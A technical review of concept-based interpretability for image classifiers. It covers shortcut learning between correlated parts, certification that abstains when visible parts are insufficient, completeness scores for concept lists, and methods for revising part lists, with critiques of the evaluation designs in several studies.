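Accurate image-level labels would not remove every shortcut. Many birds with a yellow belly also have a yellow breast, so a predictor can learn to recognise one and predict both. Heidemann and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 by removing the bill from a photograph of a bird. Their model still predicted three concepts about the bill with high confidence, and it still predicted two of them with high confidence after they removed the whole head.

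Editing photographs by hand is slow, so one proposed test needs only labels. For each pair of concepts, it compares accuracy on photographs that show both or neither with accuracy on photographs that show exactly one. On CUB, the gap was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs. The test doesn't work when two concepts are almost perfectly correlated, because hardly any photographs show only one of them.

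The researchers used computer-generated scenes to control the correlation between shapes. They trained models to detect six shapes, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), and tested them on scenes where the shapes appeared independently. As the correlation between these two shapes in the training scenes rose, the models continued to recognise the torus, but their accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43% for the icosphere. An ordinary test set has the same correlations as the training data, so it would not have revealed the problem.

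Accuracy also fell for other concepts. When cubes always appeared with cones, for example, the network became less accurate on cylinders, probably because it used shared features for cubes and cylinders. Training a separate network for each shape largely prevented this but did not solve the original problem. To address that, the researchers gave more weight to training scenes that contained only one of the correlated shapes, which raised accuracy on the icosphere from 72% to 81% at a correlation of 0.94.

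### Training the model to look in the right place

Jeon and colleagues tried to correct the location directly. Their locality-aware model cuts the photograph into overlapping patches and uses CLIP to score how well each patch matches each concept. It uses these scores to learn a typical feature pattern for each concept. A penalty during training discourages the model from predicting a concept from regions that do not resemble that concept's pattern.

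The researchers compared it with two earlier concept bottleneck models that also learn without human concept labels. The results for birds were:

| Measure | LfCBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright area contains the marked point | 65% | 54% | 72% |
| Overlap with the part's box (IoU) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Coverage of the part's box | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Concept score left after blacking out the box | 87% | 90% | 79% |

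Another check with CUB's human annotations gave a similar ranking. But the first three measures come from Grad-CAM maps, and the training penalty acts on almost the same quantity that Grad-CAM displays. Coverage also rose much more than IoU, which means the new model's bright areas were larger, and a larger area is more likely to contain the marked point.

The deletion test in the last row is better evidence, since it changes the photograph. The model improves on this test, but about four fifths of the score remains when the part is gone. The researchers did not black out an unrelated area for comparison, so even the drop of one fifth may not be entirely due to losing the part. The model therefore bases its concept predictions on the right region more often than its predecessors did, but it still relies heavily on the rest of the bird.

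### Answers only when the visible parts suffice

A classifier that reports parts can also decline to answer when the parts do not determine the class. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *What You See Is What You Certify*. Their table of classes is a strict part list that gives the permitted variants of every part for each species. A program compares the reported parts with the table and issues a certificate if exactly one species fits.

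The system, called OCVE, first outlines the parts. It then crops each one, paints everything outside the outline grey and uses a separate network to classify the part's variant. If the system cannot find a part or the network's confidence is too low, it reports the part as unseen. In one picture of a computer-generated FunnyBird without a tail, the other four parts matched two species, so OCVE abstained. For the same picture, a jointly trained concept bottleneck model reported a tail and certified the wrong species.

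The researchers left 10 of the 50 FunnyBirds species out of training to make such guesses detectable. These species combine familiar parts in new ways, so a model that infers a part from the beak it usually appears with will often be wrong. The joint model issued certificates for 46% of the pictures of these species, and 93% of those certificates were wrong. OCVE issued certificates for 52% of the pictures, and 0.4% of its certificates were wrong.

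In a second test, the researchers started with pictures whose visible parts identified the species, then greyed out a decisive part, so the right response was to abstain. OCVE still named a single species in 2.3% of cases, while the joint model issued a certificate in 60%.

Ngo and colleagues also measured how often the joint model copied a familiar combination. When it misread a part, it chose a variant that usually accompanies one of the bird's other parts 75% of the time. That figure needs a comparison, because a part with few variants leaves few wrong answers, and about 60% would be expected from the variants' frequencies alone. For OCVE, the rate was 64%, against an expected 62%. A more direct measure greys out the other part:

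λ = share of readings that give the usual companion − the same share with the other part greyed out

The measure covers only pictures in which the usual companion is the wrong answer, and its average was 0.055 for the joint model and −0.004 for OCVE. Hiding the other part removed about two fifths of the joint model's copying, so relying on that part explains some but not all of the model's errors.

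The comparison is somewhat unfair to the joint model, which had learned from class-level labels to report parts that were missing from the picture. After the researchers retrained it on visible parts only and let it report parts as unseen, 60% of its certificates were still wrong. Under the same conditions, separate networks that saw the whole picture had an error rate of 5.6%. When each network saw only a window around its part, the rate was about 1% or less, even if the window included neighbouring parts.

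Photographs were harder. On traffic signs with new combinations of features, 67% of the certificates from isolated networks were wrong, compared with 99.8% for the joint model. For CUB species left out of training, the researchers instead certified a species if ignoring any one region of the bird left the answer unchanged. About 18% of these certificates were wrong, compared with 34% for a network that read all attributes from the whole bird.

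Certificates are also less reliable when the part list contains errors. When Ngo and colleagues replaced 5% of the entries in the FunnyBirds table with wrong variants, the share of wrong certificates rose from 0.5% to 4.4%. With 10% of entries wrong, it reached 11%.

### What part labels add, and what they cost

When a classifier is trained on part labels, researchers can test a requirement such as "black leg → this species" in two separate steps. They can cover the leg and see whether the leg score falls, then change the leg score and see whether the species score follows. With an ordinary classifier, covering the leg shows only the combined effect. Part scores also allow a system to flag a part as unseen and withhold an answer. Researchers still need to test the effect of changing parts in the image, because a classifier can label parts accurately by recognising the species.

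The price in accuracy depends on how strictly the design ties each concept to its part:

| Design | Accuracy | Less restricted comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Locality-aware model, CUB | 75.2% | 78.3% (ordinary classifier) |
| Locality-aware model, cars | 79.3% | 83.5% (ordinary classifier) |
| Concept bottleneck with image-level labels, CUB | 58.2% | 72.6% (class-level labels) |
| Probe on scores from 33-pixel patches, CUB | 42.8% | 72.1% (features from most or all of the photograph) |
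| OCVE, complete FunnyBirds of familiar species | 82% | 93% (joint concept bottleneck) |

Ngo and colleagues found that the table of parts did not improve accuracy or robustness on familiar species compared with an ordinary classifier trained fairly. It helped only with new combinations of parts.

Class-level labels take little work to collect, but they train the model to predict parts that are hidden in the photograph. Image-level labels reduce that problem but require someone to judge every concept in every photograph. OCVE also needs the location of each part, given as masks or marked points. The locality-aware model avoids human labels during training. It uses GPT-4o to supply the concepts and CLIP to locate them, so errors from both can carry over into its concept scores.

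## How part lists prove incomplete and how they are revised

A classifier may use something that is not on its part list because it learned a shortcut, because the people who wrote the list forgot a real part of the object, or because they described a part too broadly. All three produce counterexamples, so the satisfaction rate is not enough to distinguish them. The remedy is to retrain the classifier in the first case, add an entry to the list in the second, and split an entry in the third.

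### A mast, a window and some trees

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares the concepts that its classifiers use with the parts marked in PartImageNet. One concept responded to the masts of ships. A mast belongs to the ship, but no marked part includes it, so the list lacks a legitimate part. Another concept responded to the windows of a minivan. The annotators had marked the van in larger pieces, so the list is too coarse.

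A classifier may also associate an object with something that is not part of it. In *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) found that GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, associates zebras with a set of pictures of trees. These pictures matched the background in a photograph of a zebra. Trees are not part of a zebra, so if the prediction depends on them, the classifier is using a shortcut.

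When a classifier seems to rely on a feature that isn't on the list, a reviewer can start by checking where the feature is. If it is outside the object, it is probably a shortcut. If it is inside a listed part, the entry for that part is too coarse. If it is elsewhere on the object, the list is missing an entry. The reviewer then has to edit the image to confirm that the classifier depends on the feature, for example by removing the mast, covering the windows or placing the zebra in front of a wall.

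A person still has to decide whether a feature should count as evidence for the class, because its location alone does not always show this. The rubber bands on a lobster's claws are on the animal, but a fisherman put them there, so they are a shortcut. In a kitchen, there is no single object to separate from its surroundings.

### What part annotations leave out

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built their classifiers so that they could see what the networks used. One component re-expresses the numbers in a layer as a few active concepts from a set of 8,192 or 16,384. The class score is then an exact sum of contributions from these concepts, and the strength of each concept is an exact sum of contributions from pixels. In one picture of a school bus, a concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the class score. The score fell faster when the researchers deleted concepts in order of their contribution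 than when they ordered the deletions by earlier measures of importance.

Several of these concepts had no counterpart in the annotations. Besides masts and windows, the researchers show concepts for grass, helmets, a floral dress and the blaze on a dog's face. They present these as examples and do not count how often such mismatches occur. The examples mix real parts of the object with things that do not belong to it, such as grass.

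The mast is missing from an existing dataset that marks only two to five parts per kind of object. Its annotators were not trying to list everything that identifies a ship, so the omission does not show that people would forget masts if asked for a part list.

Earlier researchers judged a concept's consistency by its overlap with an annotated part, so a concept for masts would fail because nobody had annotated them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues replaced the annotations with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and measured whether a concept highlights similar things in different pictures. Their score agreed reasonably well with people's ratings of how interpretable the concepts were, with a rank correlation above 0.7 for 20 of the 38 participants.

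The new score avoids the problem of incomplete lists, but it cannot replace a list, because a concept that always responds to grass is as consistent as one that always responds to masts.

People also need a name for a concept before they can decide whether it belongs on a list. The researchers tried software that picks the best-matching English word. Its best suggestion out of three was "rugby" for a concept they describe as "person with shirt" and "flexible" for one they describe as "limbs". A reviewer who saw only the words might reject a legitimate part or accept something the classifier doesn't use.

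### The concept that most engineers missed

Taparia and colleagues provide more direct evidence about people. They showed 19 machine-learning engineers several sets of pictures, with each set representing one concept, and asked which concepts GoogLeNet needs to classify a zebra, without revealing that the network responded to all of the concepts. Every engineer chose "stripes" and some chose "mud", but most missed "running". The researchers conclude that engineers cannot think of all the concepts that activate a network.

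The result is weaker evidence about part lists than it seems, because the engineers chose from pictures instead of writing a list, and they answered a question about what the network uses rather than what it should use.

The label "running" is misleading too. To produce the pictures, a program queried a second model about patches of zebra photographs, including their backgrounds, and kept 20 words from the answers. An image generator then drew pictures for one of these words. After each round, the program adjusted the generator towards the pictures with the higher sensitivity score, which is the share of zebra photographs whose class score would rise if the network's internal numbers moved slightly towards the concept. The pictures that began with "running" ended up showing trees, and a part list that omits trees may be better than one that includes them.

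In a larger survey, 50 people each saw ten class photographs, each shown with two concepts, one taken from photographs of the class by an earlier method and one from the generator. People without a computing background missed the generator's concept 92% of the time and the earlier method's concept 7% of the time. For people with a computing background, the figures were 65% and 10%. The gap is partly due to the pictures, since a patch taken from a photograph of a zebra still looks like part of a zebra.

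None of these experiments tested directly for omitted parts. A direct test would have people write a list first and then show them further parts from other sources. Any parts they accepted but had not listed would be the ones they forgot.

A list can also become outdated when the classifier changes. GoogLeNet relied about equally on the tiger's colours and on a blurry background, so Taparia and colleagues trained it further on 100 generated pictures of tigers. Afterwards, their method found a new concept, "whiskers". A list of what the earlier version used would not have included it.

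### How much accuracy the listed concepts can recover

A developer would like to know whether a list is complete without waiting for someone to notice a missing mast. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this. It measures how much of a model's accuracy someone can recover from a set of concepts alone:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

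A_model is the model's accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy possible when only the concepts are known. To estimate A_concepts, the researchers do the following:

1. represent each concept by a direction in one of the model's layers;
2. measure how strongly each region of the picture matches each direction, and set weak matches to zero;
3. train a small network to rebuild the layer's numbers from these strengths;
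4. pass the rebuilt numbers through the rest of the model and count the correct predictions.

Suppose a model with ten classes is 90% accurate, and guessing is 10% accurate. If the model is 74% accurate when it uses the rebuilt numbers, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80, which means the listed concepts recover 80% of the model's accuracy above chance.

The earlier audit of bird classifiers allows a similar calculation with human labels instead of directions. Accuracy was 37.5% from the labels and 72.6% from a concept bottleneck model, and guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%. The labels' gain over guessing is therefore about 0.51 of the model's gain.

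The completeness score can jump suddenly as concepts are added to a list. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that answers yes if an odd number of its features are present, where each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each feature but one is present can still only guess the model's answer, so completeness stays at 0 until the list includes every feature, when it jumps to 1. A concept's value therefore depends on which others are already on the list. The researchers credit each concept with its average contribution over all the combinations it could join. With two features, each contributes 0 alone and 1 when it joins the other, so each is credited with 0.5.

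### Why a high score can accompany the wrong list

Completeness measures whether a list is sufficient to recover the model's accuracy, not whether its entries are legitimate. For a fish classifier trained on planted backgrounds, the list "plate, water, grass" could score close to 1. Yeh and colleagues give both animal heads and background grass as examples of the regional concepts they hope to discover.

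A list can also score 1 while lacking a part that the model uses. If antennae are visible whenever claws are, the small network can predict the antennae from the claws. A researcher would then find the list complete even if the model relied only on the antennae.

The directions may carry more information than their names suggest, as the bird classifiers' concept scores did. They may also be meaningless, because a large enough set of arbitrary directions can preserve most of the information in a layer. Yeh and colleagues warn that if completeness is very high but the concepts make little sense to people, the model may be relying on other concepts that are hard to explain.

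Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal predictions. If the model and the rebuilt version are both 90% accurate but misclassify different photographs, they disagree on 20% of all photographs even though completeness is 1.

A low score is more informative, but it could mean either that the list lacks something the model relies on or that the directions represent the listed concepts badly. Either way, the score does not show what to add. Choosing additions by how much they raise the score would be a mistake, because if the model relies on plates, adding "plate" may raise the score most.

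### Adding what the classifier was found to use

Nawar expects people to overlook concepts when they write a list, a problem he calls the knowledge gap, so his system includes a revision loop. The loop starts with the extra concepts that workers have named on the saliency maps. If a map yields a combination of concepts that is not on the list, people rate how typical it is of the class, and their rating determines whether it is added.

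For example, if the map for a lobster highlights the tail fan, people might rate "red tail fan" as typical, and it becomes a requirement. If the map highlights the plate, they should rate it low, and the plate stays off the list but remains in the record of learned evidence.

In one session, the lobster list grew from 22 requirements to 28 and the shark list from 14 to 19, so the original lists contained 79% and 74% of the final requirements.

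These figures do not measure how much people forget. A new combination of two parts already listed counts as an addition. Nawar's simulations also assumed that an expert supplies only 60% of the relevant requirements, so some of the growth may result from that assumption.

The final lists are probably incomplete too. If the original lists contained 60% of the relevant requirements, the full lists would have about 37 entries for lobsters and 23 for sharks. The loop can find only what this classifier used in these photographs, so people never rate the relevant parts that it ignored.

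Nawar separates concepts that the model uses in a single photograph from those it uses across a class, and advises caution about applying the former to the whole class. A revised part list for lobsters should therefore not require parsley just because it was important in one photograph.

He also defines a measure called "mechanism plausibility", which is based partly on how often the model uses a combination that nobody had proposed. A high value indicates that the model often uses the combination, but this is not a reason to accept the combination, since a classifier that always uses the plate would give the plate a high value.

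### Refining a definition on borderline images

Nawar's loop finds missing entries by examining the classifier. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for pictures that are hard to judge. The system helps people define subjective categories, such as "healthy food", and turns the definition into instructions for a vision-language model, which acts as the classifier.

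The user first sorts proposed subcategories into those that belong and those that don't. The system then shows a batch of pictures that all raise the same doubt, such as salads with creamy dressing. The user labels each picture and can add a comment, for example that a light drizzle is acceptable. A language model drafts several new definitions, and the system keeps the one that best matches all the user's labels so far. The user can edit this definition before the next round.

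Nine people each took part in two sessions of about 90 minutes, on different categories. In one they used this system, and in the other they searched for borderline pictures and revised the definition themselves. Afterwards, each person labelled 200 new pictures. The researchers compared these labels with the classifier's using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pictures.

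| Category and method | F1 with the initial description | F1 with the refined definition |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading promises of rewards, with the system | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Misleading promises of rewards, by hand | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the system | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The system improved the definition in both categories, but each row represents only four or five people. For healthy food, the two groups also differed greatly in how well the model matched their ideas at the start. It already matched the ideas of the people who worked by hand well, so there was little left to improve.

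The manual sessions provide some of the better evidence that people overlook things. Participants ran about seven searches on average and often stayed with one kind of uncertain case, such as healthy food served with fried food. One said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions." With the system, people also considered high-carbohydrate meals and dishes still being prepared.

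Wang and colleagues define what belongs to a category, not which parts should identify it, but borderline pictures could also expose part requirements that are too coarse. Someone who has written "claw → lobster" and then sees crabs and crayfish will realise that the entry must specify the claw's colour or shape, or include a second part. They can make this revision without consulting the classifier, so the revised entry does not depend on what the classifier uses.

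### Retraining on the concepts that people accept

Nawar revises the list without changing the classifier. *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (Chai, Qi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a method, AACA, that uses people's judgements to change the training data and then the model, rather than the list.

Workers see a photograph next to its saliency map and write down valid concepts, which should help to identify the class, and confounded concepts, which caused the model's error. In the paper's example, a model labelled an art studio as a museum because of a leather bag, and the valid concept was a camera. For each class, the system keeps the ten concepts that workers named most often.

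An image generator then makes new pictures from prompts such as an art studio containing a camera. The system gives priority to pictures that the model is uncertain about and that do not resemble the confounded concepts. It adds these to the training set, and the researchers retrain the model.

The test of the method covered 12 kinds of indoor scene and used workers' annotations of 240 photographs. Adding 1,500 pictures raised accuracy from 86.75% to 89.92%. Accuracy was lower than 89.92% when 500, 1,000 or 2,000 were added, so the headline figure is the best of four results.

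Chai and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the valid concepts, which gave 87.42% accuracy with the same number of pictures. They attribute the difference between human and GPT-4 concepts to people's finer vocabulary, such as "laptop" where GPT-4 wrote "computer". When they used the human concepts but added pictures without selecting them, accuracy was only 86.4% or 87.6%, depending on which of their results is used. Much of the gain therefore came from selecting the pictures.

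Higher accuracy also does not show that the retrained model uses the valid concepts. The researchers counted objects in the training pictures and found that their frequencies had moved closer to those in the validation set, but this describes only the data. A researcher would still have to cover the camera in new photographs to find out whether the model depends on it.

The example also shows that an entry based on one photograph can do harm. Many art studios contain no camera. If "camera" becomes a valid concept for the class and the generator draws hundreds of studios with cameras, the model may learn a new shortcut that people have approved. The vote among workers reduces this risk, but only if most of them think about the class as a whole rather than the picture in front of them.

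### When every model passes

Revision becomes circular if parts are added to the list just because the model uses them. In the first section's hypothetical example, claws were visible in 80 photographs. The classifier used the claws in 48 of them and the antennae in 12. Suppose it used only the plate in the remaining 20, and that a photograph passes if the classifier meets any requirement on the list.

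| Part list | Photographs that pass | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claw | 48 of 80 | 60% |
| Claw, antenna | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Claw, antenna, white plate | 80 of 80 | 100% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Adding the antenna corrects a real omission, but adding the plate makes the test worthless, because a classifier that used only plates would also score 100%. A higher rate after revision therefore doesn't show that the classifier is better, or even that the list is.

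Few people would accept a plate as part of a lobster, but the map can also bias their ratings of more plausible parts. A worker who sees that the classifier recognised a lobster correctly and that the map highlights its legs has a reason to rate legs as typical, and might have rated "red leg" much lower without the map. Yeh and colleagues point to the opposite problem, that concepts people suggest may contain confirmation bias. The test then covers only what its designers already expected to find.

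Even honest ratings do not remove the bias, because the classifier determines which candidates people rate. If a list lacks ten legitimate parts and the classifier uses three of them, the loop proposes only those three. The revised list then suits this classifier better than a rival that uses the other seven, so comparing the two would be unfair.

### Blind raters, new photographs and old versions

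People who decide on additions to the part list should not know what the model used. They could see each candidate's name and a few example pictures, without a saliency map or a prediction. Some candidates should be parts the model did not use, and others background objects. These candidates could come from borderline pictures, other classifiers, or an agent that chooses which attributes to test. The background objects also serve as a check on the raters, since someone who accepts "plate" as a part is not judging carefully.

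Taparia and colleagues came close to asking such a blind question when they did not tell the engineers that GoogLeNet responded to every set of pictures. To revise a part list, they would have had to ask which concepts should identify a zebra. In another experiment, eight computer science students and GPT-4o rated generated pictures without access to the network's internal numbers. Taparia and colleagues consider it a drawback that these ratings were not specific to the model, but that would be an advantage when revising a part list.

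The final test needs photographs that were not used to revise the list. If a revision adds "orange claw, parsley" because the classifier used both in photograph 17, that photograph is certain to satisfy the new requirement, but the requirement may not apply to any photograph in a new set. The simplest solution is to divide the photographs at the start, use one half to revise the list, and compute the satisfaction rate on the other.

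Researchers should also keep every version of the list, with the source of each addition, its ratings and the reason for accepting it. They can then report the rate under both the original and the revised list. If the rate rises from 60% to 75%, readers can look up the additions that caused the increase and judge them.

The three revision methods meet these conditions only in part:

| Study | What changes | Judges unaware of what the model used | New images for the final test | Record of versions |
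|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nawar | The part list | No | No | Size of the list before and after |
| Wang and colleagues | The definition, and with it the classifier | No | Yes, 200 per category | A definition and a score for every round |
| Chai and colleagues | The training set and the model | No | Uncertain | Original model kept for comparison |

In Nawar's experiments, whoever prepared the answers had seen the saliency maps, and the satisfaction rates came from the same photographs that had prompted additions to the part lists. Wang and colleagues show each user the classifier's decision and its reasons next to the user's own labels. The same user also labels the final test pictures, so the result measures agreement with the user's revised view, which the classifier may have influenced.

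Chai and colleagues drew the photographs for annotation at random from the validation set and defined success as better performance on that set. Unless they removed those photographs before measuring accuracy, the test was not independent of the revision. The effect may be small with 240 annotated photographs, but excluding them would have almost no downside.
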